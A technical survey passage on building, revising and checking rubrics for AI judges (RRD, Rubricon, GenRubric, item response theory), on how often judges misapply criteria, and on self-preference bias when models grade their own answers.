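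Each new criterion must then pass two filters. One discards it if it favors answers from Llama 3 8B, a small model, over those from GPT-4o. The other uses a model to reject criteria that largely repeat existing ones. The splitting continues until the filters have rejected 15 proposals. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20 by the third pass, and harder tasks had longer final rubrics.

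The design follows from an upper bound on how often a rubric picks the wrong answer. In simplified form, the error rate is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma w}\right)$$

where $w$ contains the weights, $\mu$ how strongly each criterion leans toward the better answer, and $\Sigma$ the variances and correlations of the criteria's errors. Adding criteria that lean the right way increases the numerator. But if their errors are correlated, the denominator grows too. For $m$ equally good and equally weighted criteria, with a correlation of $r$ between the errors of any two, the fraction is the same as for

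$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent criteria. Ten criteria with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth only 10/5.5 = 1.8 independent ones, so splitting a criterion into many overlapping parts gains little.

The last step sets the weights. "States the daily maximum" and "warns against exceeding the daily maximum" will nearly always get the same verdict, so equal weights would count one point twice. RRD reduces this double counting with whitening, a standard way of removing correlations from data. Two criteria that always agree get a weight of about 0.71 each, for a total of 1.41 instead of 2. RRD estimates the correlations from the judge's verdicts on unlabeled answers, so this step needs no human preferences.

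The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each method chose the right answer. PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) contains about 10,000 human preferences between chatbot answers. The same model wrote the rubrics and judged the answers.

| Method | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
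| Rubric from the task alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Rubric from the task and sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| RRD, weights chosen by a model | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
| RRD, whitened weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

On JudgeBench, most of GPT-4o's improvement came from the sample answers, which raised its accuracy by about 24 points before any splitting or filtering. On PPE, rubrics written with sample answers still did slightly worse than no rubric, and outperformed it only after RRD revised them.

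Revising a rubric against sample answers also helped much more when some or all of the answers came from another model. GPT-4o reached 73.3% on JudgeBench with samples from itself and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 72.4% with samples from Gemini alone, and 62.3% with only its own. Shen and colleagues suggest that another model's answers expose the generator to different ways of reasoning. Gemini may also have solved more of the problems, in which case its answers contained facts that GPT-4o could copy into the criteria.

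They also trained two small models on 4,000 everyday chat prompts, using rewards from RRD's rubrics. Qwen3-4B's reward rose by 150–160% during training, compared with 10–20% under older rubric methods. But each method uses its own reward, so a larger rise may only mean that the rubric was harder to satisfy at the start. On the doctors' criteria in the hard part of HealthBench, a better test, Qwen3-4B gained 16.0 points on instruction following and 12.5 on completeness, but only 5.5 on accuracy.

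RRD doesn't check whether judges can apply the narrower criteria consistently. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) scores each way of splitting a criterion on four properties: how much it separates the sample answers, how far different judges agree, how stable the scores are, and how similar the verdicts on the parts are. It then combines an answer's scores on the parts with a formula close to taking the lowest one, so that an answer can't make up for failing one part by passing the others.

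### Rubricon

Rubricon comes from Handshake AI, a company that supplies AI developers with work by human experts. For each task, GPT-5.1 writes five draft rubrics, working from the task, five of its own sample answers and any expert material provided. Llama 3.1 8B supplies three weaker answers for comparison. The judge, GPT-5 mini, checks every criterion three times against all eight answers, and the draft that gives the GPT-5.1 answers the highest average edge over the Llama answers becomes the starting point.

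The pipeline then adds criteria in four steps:

1. **Gap fill** takes useful criteria from the four rejected drafts. It first excludes those that every answer passes every time, and those that all the weak answers pass and all the strong ones fail.
2. **Prompt coverage** breaks the task into its separate requirements and writes a criterion for any that the rubric covers only partly or not at all.
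3. **Negative probing** has GPT-5.1 write a deliberately bad answer that the rubric might let through. A second call, without the rubric, lists the answer's defects. A third turns the defects that the rubric misses into new criteria.
4. **Completeness probing** does the same with an answer that GPT-5.1 writes to satisfy every criterion. The reviewing call looks for anything that a good answer would still need.

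Negative probing could produce an answer to the acetaminophen question that gives the right dose, the daily maximum and the advice to see a doctor, but then tells the person to take ibuprofen and aspirin as well. The reviewer sees only the question and this answer, so the rubric can't influence what it focuses on.

The last step, pruning, removes every criterion that has an edge below −0.10 or that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy, as judged by a model. The steps can then run again on the shorter rubric.

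To measure the effect of each step, Tkachenko and colleagues calculated ρ against the expert rubrics, using eight new answers per task. The table gives the average over four benchmarks during the first round:

| After this step | Criteria per rubric | Mean ρ | Change in ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draft (average of the five) | 20.6 | 0.359 | – |
| Selection by edge | 20.6 | 0.364 | +0.005 |
| Gap fill | 23.9 | 0.362 | −0.002 |
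| Prompt coverage | 24.6 | 0.362 | 0 |
| Negative probing | 28.3 | 0.388 | +0.026 |
| Completeness probing | 31.0 | 0.395 | +0.007 |
| Pruning | 26.7 | 0.408 | +0.013 |

Negative probing made the largest difference (0.026), mainly because of PRBench, the law and finance benchmark, where ρ rose from 0.417 to 0.471. Gap fill added almost as many criteria but produced no gain. This suggests that criteria found by searching for particular defects help more than criteria left over from other drafts that GPT-5.1 wrote from the same prompt.

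Selection by edge gained only 0.005 and takes about 2,500 judge calls per task (five drafts × about 20 criteria × eight answers × three checks). The gain may be small because five drafts by the same generator are probably much alike.

The average gain from pruning in the table is uncertain because it comes mostly from ProfBench, which has only 28 tasks here but counts as much toward the average as HealthBench, which has 1,704. Pruning raised ρ by 0.047 on ProfBench and lowered it by 0.022 on ACE, a set of everyday consumer tasks. Without ProfBench, the average gain is about 0.001. In the second round, however, pruning improved results on all four benchmarks, while the criteria added just before it had improved none of them by more than 0.001.

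The edge that pruning relies on is also noisy. If both models satisfy a criterion half the time, its true edge is 0, but with only five strong and three weak answers, its measured edge will fall below the −0.10 pruning threshold by chance in 38% of cases. Pruning would also remove a useful criterion, one that the strong model satisfies 70% of the time and the weak model 50%, in about 18% of cases. Repeating the judge's checks doesn't reduce this noise, because it comes from having so few answers.

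#### An example

In one HealthBench conversation, a user asks whether over-the-counter medicine is enough for a friend who has eaten peanuts, has severe throat swelling and difficulty breathing, and is turning pale. Rubricon's selected draft has 19 criteria, including calling emergency services, using an epinephrine injector and not relying on over-the-counter drugs. The draft's ranking of the eight answers correlated with the doctors' ranking at ρ = 0.613.

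Gap fill then added criteria such as "does not invent personal medical history", and ρ fell to 0.420. Pruning removed several criteria that begin with "does not", including some from the original draft, because a weak answer could satisfy them by saying very little. Points for such criteria only narrow the gap between good and bad answers. After pruning, ρ rose to 0.925.

But pruning also removed the criterion "does not give advice that could reasonably increase risk", such as telling the friend to walk or run. Perhaps none of the eight answers made that mistake, in which case the criterion could not affect their ranking. A later model might make it, and the pruned rubric would have no criterion against it. A criterion with a negative weight would penalize the mistake without giving points to answers that say nothing on the subject, but Rubricon uses only positive weights.

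#### Results against other methods

After two rounds, Rubricon's average ρ was 0.428, against 0.393 for RRD, the best of the other methods. The last column of the table gives accuracy on the human preferences in RubricBench.

| Method | ProfBench | ACE | PRBench | HealthBench | Mean ρ | RubricBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues' generator | 0.361 | 0.225 | 0.226 | 0.172 | 0.246 | 52.9 |
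| The same, with sample answers and expert material | 0.267 | 0.301 | 0.353 | 0.279 | 0.300 | 52.4 |
| OpenRubrics | 0.202 | 0.276 | 0.071 | 0.119 | 0.167 | 57.5 |
| Codex agent with no fixed procedure | 0.283 | 0.333 | 0.363 | 0.294 | 0.318 | 59.3 |
| RRD | 0.394 | 0.316 | 0.497 | 0.365 | 0.393 | 58.7 |
| Rubricon | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.516 | 0.388 | 0.428 | 59.8 |

Comparing Rubricon with RRD and the Codex agent is fair, since all three used GPT-5.1 and had the same material. The two trained generators are much smaller models, and Lv and colleagues trained theirs on long research reports, so their low scores are weak evidence about training as an approach. The differences between the top methods on RubricBench are well within the standard error of nearly two points. Rubricon therefore has an advantage in agreement with expert rubrics, but hardly any in agreement with people's choices.

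The generator also used expert material for PRBench, where it received an expert's step-by-step reasoning, and for HealthBench, where it received a doctor's answer. It had neither for ProfBench and ACE.

Even the best correlations are moderate. At a ρ of 0.43, the generated and expert rubrics often rank the same answers differently. This may partly reflect small differences in quality among the eight answers, which came from recent commercial models, and partly faults in the expert rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues do not report how well two expert rubrics for the same task would agree, so it is hard to say how much room for improvement is left.

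#### Length

A simpler approach is to keep all the criteria from the five drafts. This merged rubric reached 0.402, nearly as high as a full round of Rubricon, without any probing or pruning. It had 103 criteria per task, many of them duplicates, while the final Rubricon rubrics averaged 32 and so need about a third as many judge calls.

Long rubrics also dilute the most important criteria. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) measures this with failure score retention, the largest share of points an answer can keep after failing one essential criterion and passing everything else. In the three-part acetaminophen rubric, an answer that omits only the dose keeps 4 of 9 points, or 0.44. With ten more criteria worth 3 points each, it would keep 34 of 39, or 0.87. A rubric that is better at ranking typical answers can therefore be worse at catching a single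 serious omission.

Some other methods didn't work. When models were asked to remove duplicates, they either deleted distinct criteria or left the duplicates in. Including expert rubrics from other tasks as examples, as RubricRAG does, gave no improvement. RubricRAG's generator was a 14-billion-parameter model, which may have benefited more from examples than GPT-5.1 with Rubricon's detailed instructions. Turning the differences between an answer and an expert's answer into criteria also failed, because the new criteria penalized correct answers that took a different approach.

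#### Training on Rubricon's rubrics

Tkachenko and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 1,204 HealthBench questions, once with Rubricon's rubrics as the reward and once with RRD's. They used the doctors' rubrics to grade both versions on 500 other questions. The version trained on Rubricon's rubrics scored 0.739 and the other 0.708, a relative improvement of 4.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores was 0.021 to 0.043. The untrained model scored about 0.61.

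The judge that supplied the training reward also did this grading, which could favor answers that suit that judge. The gap remained when GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 5 regraded the same answers (0.027 and 0.035). Scores varied far more between these two judges than the gap did, with the Rubricon version at 0.675 under GPT-5 mini and 0.571 under Claude. The comparison leaves out training on the doctors' rubrics and on the first draft, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from revision.

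Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review generated rubrics before use. Handshake AI has a commercial interest in that advice and in the success of its own method, and no independent group has yet repeated the comparison. The advice is still reasonable, because even the best generated rubrics often disagree with the experts' rubrics.

### Training a generator against its own rubrics

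Rubricon repeats its whole procedure for every task. *GenRubric* moves the checking into training, so that the generator then writes an improved rubric in one call. It starts from models trained on generated rubrics and applies reinforcement learning without further human labels.

For each question, the generator writes eight rubrics. A fixed model answers the question once under each rubric, with that rubric in its prompt, and a judge then grades all eight answers with all eight rubrics. The main reward for rubric $i$ is

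$$r_i=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{s_{ij}}{P_j}$$

where $m$ is the number of valid rubrics, $s_{ij}$ is the score of the answer written from rubric $i$ under rubric $j$, and $P_j$ is the most points that rubric $j$ can give.

Suppose there are three rubrics for the acetaminophen question, and an answer's score on each is the fraction of criteria it meets. Rubric A requires only the dose, B adds the daily maximum, and C also adds when to see a doctor. An answer that covers exactly what A requires scores 1 on A, 1/2 on B and 1/3 on C, an average of 0.61. The equivalent answer for B averages 0.89 and the one for C averages 1, so the generator learns to write rubrics like C.

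Smaller rewards encourage rubrics that give different answers different scores, and individual criteria that some answers pass and others fail. A penalty applies when two criteria in a rubric give the same verdict on every answer. Each criterion's reward applies only to its own text, so bad criteria don't reduce the reward for a good one in the same rubric.

*GenRubric* compared generated rubrics with expert rubrics on 700 tasks in health, finance, law and research. For the 14-billion-parameter generator, ρ was 0.160 before any training, 0.383 after learning from existing rubrics and 0.457 after reinforcement learning. GPT-5.2, which had no special training, reached 0.434. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning came from the main reward. In the 8-billion-parameter version, that reward alone raised ρ from 0.324 to 0.438, and adding the other rewards raised it to 0.452. These figures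 are not comparable with Rubricon's, because the tasks, answers and judge were different.

Like RubricHub's pooling, the method can't correct an omission that all the rubrics share. The main reward also does little to discourage useless criteria. If rubric C also required a history of the drug, the answer from C would include one and still score 1 under all three rubrics, while the answers from A and B would lose points under C. This favors long rubrics, and GenRubric's average about 1,270 tokens (pieces of words), compared with 650 for GPT-5.2's. The penalty for repeated verdicts removes a useless criterion only if its verdicts happen to match another's.

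The results are weaker for answers of similar quality. When *GenRubric* kept only the three answers that the expert rubric ranked highest, the 8-billion-parameter generator had a ρ of 0.209 and GPT-5.2 had 0.171. Correlations usually fall when the range of quality is narrower, but developers comparing strong models would use a rubric on answers this close in quality.

### Choosing criteria with item response theory

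*CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses methods from educational testing to choose criteria from an existing pool. It first removes criteria that judges apply inconsistently.

An earlier method kept a criterion only if all the judges agreed on every answer. This is very strict. If each of three judges makes mistakes 4.5% of the time, only about a quarter of the criteria survive a test on ten answers, and with 15 answers about 13% do. The loss has nothing to do with how useful a criterion is. *CalibratedRubric* instead estimates the probability that judges will agree on it:

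$$\hat q=\frac{1+n_{\text{agree}}}{2+n_{\text{total}}}$$

If three judges agree on 14 of 15 answers, the estimated agreement rate is (14 + 1)/(15 + 2) = 0.88, and the criterion passes a threshold of 0.80. If they agree on 12 of 15, the estimate is 13/17 = 0.76, and the criterion is removed. On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human labels, filtering at this threshold raised the judges' agreement with people from a κ of 0.604 to 0.743.

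Removing criteria that are hard to apply tends to raise agreement on the rest, so this gain doesn't show that the judges improved. Some of the removed criteria may also have been important. For example, judges are less likely to agree on whether legal advice is sound than on whether it cites a statute. On the finance tasks that call for a recommendation, the same threshold kept only 286 of 624 criteria.

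The second stage uses item response theory, which test designers use to choose exam questions. It treats each AI system as a student and each criterion as a question. The probability that a system passes is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ is the criterion's difficulty (the ability at which half of the answers pass) and $a$ is its discrimination (how sharply the pass rate rises with ability). The information that a criterion provides about a system is $a^2P(1-P)$. With $a=1$ and $b=0$, this is 0.25 for a system of ability 0, which passes half the time. For a system of ability 3, which passes 95% of the time, it is only 0.045. Easy criteria therefore hardly help to compare strong systems.

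Better systems pass a criterion with a negative $a$ less often than weaker ones do, much like a criterion with a negative strong-weak edge. But $a$ is based on every system, and developers don't have to decide in advance which model is stronger. The method then adds criteria one at a time, each time choosing the one that contributes the most new information. If the rubric already separates weak systems well, a difficult criterion adds more information than another easy one.

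On the finance tasks that call for a recommendation, 49 criteria chosen this way reproduced the ranking of 15 systems as accurately as 131 criteria chosen at random. On tasks about reasoning from evidence, 28 chosen criteria matched 51 random ones. But the reference ranking came from other criteria in the same pool, not from experts, so these results show that a smaller rubric can replace a larger one, but not whether the larger one was right. The estimates of $a$ are also uncertain with so few systems, and in five of six tests a simpler model with the same $a$ for every criterion fitted better.

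The method assumes that one underlying ability explains most of the results. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which uses the same approach to calculate training rewards, likewise assumes that the probability of passing each criterion rises with a single measure of quality. A criterion such as "does not say the drug is safe with heavy drinking" may not fit this assumption. If strong and weak systems make this mistake equally often, the criterion's estimated discrimination will be low, and the method is likely to drop it. Chen, Sun and colleagues also note that the method can't recover anything missing from the pool, so another method is needed to find the gaps.

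### Revision by people

People who write criteria by hand also have to revise them. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Who Validates the Validators?* using EvalGen, a tool in which a model suggests criteria and writes code or judge prompts to check them. Meanwhile, the user grades a sample of answers, and EvalGen chooses the checks that agree best with those grades.

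Shankar and colleagues found that users need criteria to grade answers, but that grading answers changes their criteria. They called this criteria drift. For example, a user might start with "mentions side effects" and, after reading an answer that lists thirty, decide that only the serious ones should count. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular answers users had read, so users could not have written them in advance. The study was qualitative, so it can show that the effect occurs but not how common it is.

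Teachers face the same problem with exams. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) notes that a rubric written before anyone has read the students' work may omit common partial solutions or unexpected misunderstandings. It recommends that instructors confirm the scores on a sample of answers and add rules to the rubric before the model grades the rest. The sample answers in RRD and Rubricon serve the same purpose, but no person reads them.

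Criteria drift makes it harder to use expert rubrics as a reference. Experts who wrote their rubrics before reading many answers might have written different ones afterward. A generator that has seen eight answers could include a sensible criterion that the experts left out, which would lower its agreement with them.

People can also find bad criteria by looking at where they and a model disagree. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra et al., 2026) did this with GRoLTS, a 21-item checklist written by experts. Researchers use it to assess how well a study reports its methods when it sorts people into groups by how they change over time. Five models answered every item for 38 studies of post-traumatic stress disorder, and van der Kuil and colleagues compared their answers with the experts'.

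Average agreement on individual items was as low as about 10%, far below what guessing would usually give. This suggests that the models consistently interpreted these low-agreement items differently from the experts, or that the items were unclear.

The team then rewrote the checklist. They replaced vague terms with things a reader can observe, removed "if so" follow-up questions, and limited the items to information that authors normally report. They also split questions that asked about two things, so "Were confounders identified and controlled for?" would become two questions. Eight experts discussed the changes before the team tested the new version on the original studies and on studies of school achievement and juvenile delinquency.

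Agreement between the models and the experts improved, even after correction for chance. Some errors remained, but when the team kept only the items with high agreement, the models' total scores often ranked the studies much as the experts' did. The experts had answered the old version of the checklist, which the team matched to the new items. The study therefore shows that clearer wording brought the models closer to the experts' earlier judgments, but not that the experts would give the same answers to the new questions.

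Disagreement between a model and an expert also doesn't show which is right. If the model misses something that the expert can infer from the text, rewriting the item to cover only explicit statements will improve agreement but make the checklist less demanding. For a generated rubric, someone would have to read the disputed answers to decide whether to change the criterion or the judge. This takes less time than writing a rubric from scratch, because the person reads only those answers. But it can't reveal a missing criterion, since there is no verdict to disagree about.

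## How a judge applies the criteria and where it errs

Even after revision, a rubric can yield a distorted score because the judge misapplies a good criterion or because the rubric lacks one that the task needs. Chen and colleagues also treat the quality of the rubric and how faithfully the judge applies it as separate questions.

Suppose the generator left the daily maximum out of the acetaminophen rubric, so that only the dose (weight 5) and when to see a doctor (weight 1) remain. An answer gives the right dose and nothing else. A judge that wrongly passes both criteria scores it 6/6 = 1. A more accurate judge fails it on the second criterion and scores it 5/6 = 0.83. If the rubric had included the daily maximum (weight 3), the correct score would have been 5/9 = 0.56. No judge that follows the shorter rubric can give that score, regardless of its knowledge of pharmacology, because no criterion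 covers the daily maximum.

Misapplied criteria are easier to study than missing ones, since researchers can compare each verdict with a person's.

### How often judges misapply a criterion

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 cases, each with an instruction, an answer and one criterion. The criteria come from existing benchmarks of instruction following, and people wrote or checked every criterion. One is that every sentence is in the future tense, and another is that the answer sounds like a painfully shy 11-year-old girl. Nine open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters generated the answers.

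Models also supplied most of the labels. Four judges (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) first graded each answer on all its criteria at once, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which the four agreed. The same judges then graded the disputed criteria one at a time, giving reasons for each verdict. When all four agreed this time, their verdict became the label, which gave 2,034 easy cases. o3 and DeepSeek-R1 decided the rest after reading the judges' reasons, and the 1,452 cases on which they agreed became the hard set. Two people independently labeled a sample of 160 cases, and their verdicts matched 85% of the labels.

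The table shows balanced accuracy in percent. This is the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the answer meets and its accuracy on criteria the answer fails, so a judge that passes everything gets 50%.

| Judge | Easy cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9 | 63.9 |
| o3-mini | 87.2 | 70.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0 |
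| GPT-4.1 | – | 63.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7 |
| o3 | – | 84.8 |

The last three rows cannot be compared fairly with the others. The hard cases are those on which GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other judges disagreed, which lowers these models' scores, while o3's score is inflated because it helped to set the labels. The other judges still range from 56% to 83%, a large difference for models that developers might use interchangeably. Small judges did poorly even on the easy cases, where Llama 3.1 8B reached only 63.8%.

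These error rates are higher than a developer would see in ordinary use, because the benchmark includes only 3,486 disputed cases from a pool of 20,685 criteria. But it also excludes any criterion that all four judges got wrong in the same way, so it can't show how common these shared errors are.

Judges had the most trouble with criteria on format, persona, topic and general quality. GPT-4o was right about the order of items 61.3% of the time, compared with 94.7% for gpt-oss-120b, so some weaknesses are specific to the judge rather than the type of criterion. A few lines of code could check some of these criteria more reliably than any model. Judges also misapply RubricBench's human-written rubrics, whose criteria are less mechanical.

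### One criterion per call or all at once

Pan and colleagues also compared ways of asking, on a sample of easy and hard cases:

| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria at once, verdicts only | 61.0 | 63.4 |
| All criteria at once, reasons first | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| One criterion per call, verdict only | 69.0 | 75.5 |
| One criterion per call, reason first | 77.4 | 82.2 |

Grading each criterion in a separate call and having the judge write out its reasons each added between 7 and 12 points. But the benchmark's design favors both methods. It includes only cases where grading all criteria at once had led to disagreement, and its easy labels come from judges that graded one criterion at a time and gave reasons. GPT-4.1 was one of those judges, so its results on the easy cases partly reflect agreement with itself. Qwen2.5-32B did not contribute to the labels, so its 7.5-point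 gain from separate calls is better evidence. On the hard cases alone, the gain was about 5 points for Qwen and 4 for GPT-4.1.

Another test, which doesn't depend on the labels, had three judges grade the same answers from one small model. When the judges graded all criteria at once without giving reasons, GPT-5.1 found that the answers met 55% of the criteria, and GPT-4o found 80%. With separate calls and reasons, the three judges' figures ranged from 62% to 74%. Judges can agree and still be wrong, but a 25-point gap is larger than most differences a benchmark tries to detect.

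Grading each criterion in a separate call costs more because every call includes the whole answer again. Rao and Callison-Burch graded long reports from three research systems against 931 expert criteria, with one criterion per call. This cost about $112 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $18 with Gemini 3 Flash, or 4 cents and 0.7 cents per verdict. Providers often charge less for repeated text, which offsets part of the extra cost.

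Judging each criterion in a separate call can also hide how the criteria relate to each other. RiceChem contains student answers to four college chemistry questions, with yes/no verdicts from teaching assistants. Two of its rubrics have one criterion for a full explanation and another for a partial one. The judge agreed with the assistants on only 5 of 32 answers for one partial criterion and 14 of 31 for the other. The highest marks in the data fit a scheme in which a student gets credit for the full or the partial explanation, but not both. A judge that sees only the partial criterion will reasonably pass a student who gave the full explanation.

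### The task, the scale, the votes and the weights

**Showing the task.** Leaving the task out of the judge's prompt shortens every call and may keep the judge from grading by its own idea of a good answer. But the judge can't apply some criteria without the task. For example, one criterion in *RubricEval* is whether the answer includes an error message if it can't answer the user's query, and the judge has to read the query to know whether that condition applies. Pan and colleagues always included the task, so their results don't show how much including it helps.

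Compared with a yes/no criterion, a graded scale can record that an answer is partly right, but it gives the judge more ways to be wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch built CHARM-100, a set of 100 model-written chatbot conversations, to compare the formats. Its criteria include one yes/no question (factual accuracy) and four graded scales, such as helpfulness. Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label 87% of the time on the yes/no criterion and 38–58% of the time on the graded ones. On the graded criteria, it was within one step of the reference 85–93% of the time.

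This is weak evidence for yes/no criteria. A judge that always said yes would have been right 72% of the time on factual accuracy, while one that always chose the most common grade would have been right on at most 36% of answers for the graded criteria. Only one criterion was yes/no, so the difference could be due to either its format or its subject. A model also wrote the reference labels, and a second round of labeling on half of the conversations agreed with them only moderately (average κ of 0.69).

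Taking a majority vote among several judges reduces errors only if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges each err on 20% of criteria, the majority is wrong on 10.4% when their errors are independent, and on 20% when they all err on the same criteria. Either way, the developer pays for three times as many calls as with one judge.

On 506 human-labeled cases from *RubricEval*, four judges were right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed. When they disagreed, a majority vote was right 69.5% of the time, less often than o3 alone (79.9%). Having two strong models read the judges' reasons, and keeping only the cases on which both agreed, raised accuracy to 85.4% but left some criteria without a verdict.

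Running the same judge three or five times on CHARM-100 raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by at most 1.1 points and lowered GPT-5.4 nano's by 2 to 4 points. A panel of Gemini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.1 8B was less accurate than Gemini alone (57.1% against 60.4%), presumably because the two weaker judges could outvote it. Rao and Callison-Burch ran each setup only once, so the smaller differences may be noise. The choice of judge mattered far more, since Llama alone was right only 19.4% of the time. It therefore seems better to use several judges to find the criteria they disagree on, then pass those to a stronger judge or a person.

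**Weighted or equal sums.** Weights require no extra judging, but they determine how much a wrong verdict changes the score. In the three-part acetaminophen rubric, wrongly failing the dose lowers the score by 5/9 = 0.56, compared with 0.33 under equal weights, while a mistake about the doctor changes it by only 0.11. Weights therefore reduce noise if judges are reliable on the heavy criteria. On the research reports, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed slightly more often on criteria with a weight of 2 or 3 (κ of 0.57 and 0.53) than on those with a weight of 1 (0.48). Shen and colleagues' test of RRD provides more direct evidence, with model-chosen weights doing slightly better than equal ones.

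A framework also needs a rule for criteria that the judge can't assess, for example because an attachment is missing. Autorubric lets the judge mark such a criterion as not assessable and by default leaves it out of both the points earned and the maximum. If the judge can't assess the dose in an answer that meets the other two criteria, the answer scores 4/4 = 1. The framework can instead count the criterion as failed, which makes the score 4/9 = 0.44.

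### Judges that favor their own answers

A judge's mistakes may also favor particular models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models from five families answer the same questions and then grade all the answers, one criterion per call. They looked at criteria that an answer fails and counted how often the judge passed them anyway. For criteria with negative points, the equivalent mistake is to overlook the fault that the criterion describes. The measure of self-preference is

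$$\frac{\text{judge's rate of such mistakes on its own answers}}{\text{its average rate on answers from other model families}}$$

A judge that is equally lenient toward everyone has a ratio of 1.

HealthBench had no doctors' verdicts on the new answers, so the reference was the majority vote of five judges, one from each family. The table's last column shows how many points out of 100 each judge added to or took from its own total score, compared with its average effect on the scores of all twelve models.

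| Judge | Mistakes on own answers (%) | On other families' answers (%) | Ratio | Effect on own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 1.54 | +4.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.4 | 8.4 | 1.00 | −1.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.1 | 48.4 | 1.16 | +10.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.7 | 38.7 | 1.03 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 38.0 | 34.5 | 1.10 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 42.4 | 44.0 | 0.96 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 41.6 | 39.4 | 1.06 | −0.5 |
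| Qwen3 235B | 10.2 | 9.1 | 1.12 | +0.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 25.0 | 31.1 | 0.80 | +2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.0 | 24.1 | 0.71 | −0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.2 | 12.5 | 0.90 | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 0.93 | +1.5 |

GPT-5 has by far the highest ratio, and it also favored gpt-oss-120b, from the same family (1.37). All three Gemma judges are above 1, the Qwen results are mixed, and the Llama and Claude judges are below 1. The last two columns don't always agree, because the score also reflects the weights and any criteria the judge wrongly fails. GPT-5's bonus didn't change its rank, since it already led the next model by 8 points under the reference. But only about 2 points separated the third and fourth models, and a bonus of that size could easily reverse their order.

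Quality could explain some of this, because a strong model's failures are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's own answers only with answers of similar quality, GPT-5's ratio fell to 1.38, while Claude Haiku's rose from 0.90 to 1.13. The Llama judges stayed below 1.

The panel's vote is also an imperfect reference. All five judges on the panel were also being tested, and gpt-oss-120b represented GPT-5's family. This overlap pulls the ratios toward 1. Without any GPT verdicts in the vote, GPT-5's ratio rises to 1.67 and gpt-oss-120b's to 1.26. On the other hand, if GPT-5 correctly credits a point in its own answer that the panel missed, the method counts this as a mistake.

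Code avoids this problem because a program can check whether the code works. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own code failed but only 1.9% of those that other families' code failed, a ratio of about 20. Across four levels of judging difficulty, the ratio was between 7 and 15 at three of them, and at the easiest level GPT-5 made no such mistakes on its own code. A model that misunderstands a problem when it writes code may misunderstand it the same way when it judges the code, so the gap need not be favoritism.

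Whether a model recognizes its own code may also play a part. The nine open models in the study had a ratio of 1.88 on code they identified as their own and 0.72 on their own code that they didn't recognize.

#### Negative criteria and sensitive topics

To find out which criteria make self-preference worse, the researchers fitted a statistical model to 211,872 HealthBench verdicts. It estimates how much the odds of an overly favorable verdict rise when the judge grades its own answer, beyond the general difficulty of that kind of criterion. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no extra effect:

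| Kind of criterion | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Negative points | 1.08 | 1.01–1.16 |
| Communication | 6.53 | 1.13–37.7 |
| Emergency referrals | 2.15 | 1.18–3.9 |
| Global health | 2.14 | 1.11–4.1 |
| Complex responses | 1.51 | 1.12–2.0 |

Negative points have a small effect. An odds ratio of 1.08 would raise a judge's chance of overlooking a fault from, for example, 10% to 10.7%. Topics have larger effects, but their intervals are too wide to rank them reliably.

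The study doesn't test why self-preference is stronger on these criteria. Pombal and colleagues describe communication and emergency referrals as subjective, and a subjective criterion gives the judge more room to excuse an answer. But HealthBench also labels criteria by the quality they measure, and those on communication quality showed no extra self-preference, so subjectivity alone doesn't explain the pattern. A negative criterion requires the judge to find fault with the answer, which may be harder if the judge would have written the same thing.

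#### Reducing self-preference

The obvious remedy is to use a judge from a different family than the response model, but this isn't possible when a benchmark compares models from all the main families. A majority vote of judges from five families cut the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20 to 4.2 but didn't remove the effect, because the judges share some mistakes. They agreed more than chance would predict even on tests that every model's code failed, where any such agreement must come from shared errors.

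Other changes to the setup helped less. More reasoning effort didn't reduce self-preference on IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check. Grading one criterion per call made judges more accurate in *RubricEval*, but on IFEval it produced slightly more self-preference than grading all criteria at once. Dropping criteria on which judges disagree did reduce self-preference.

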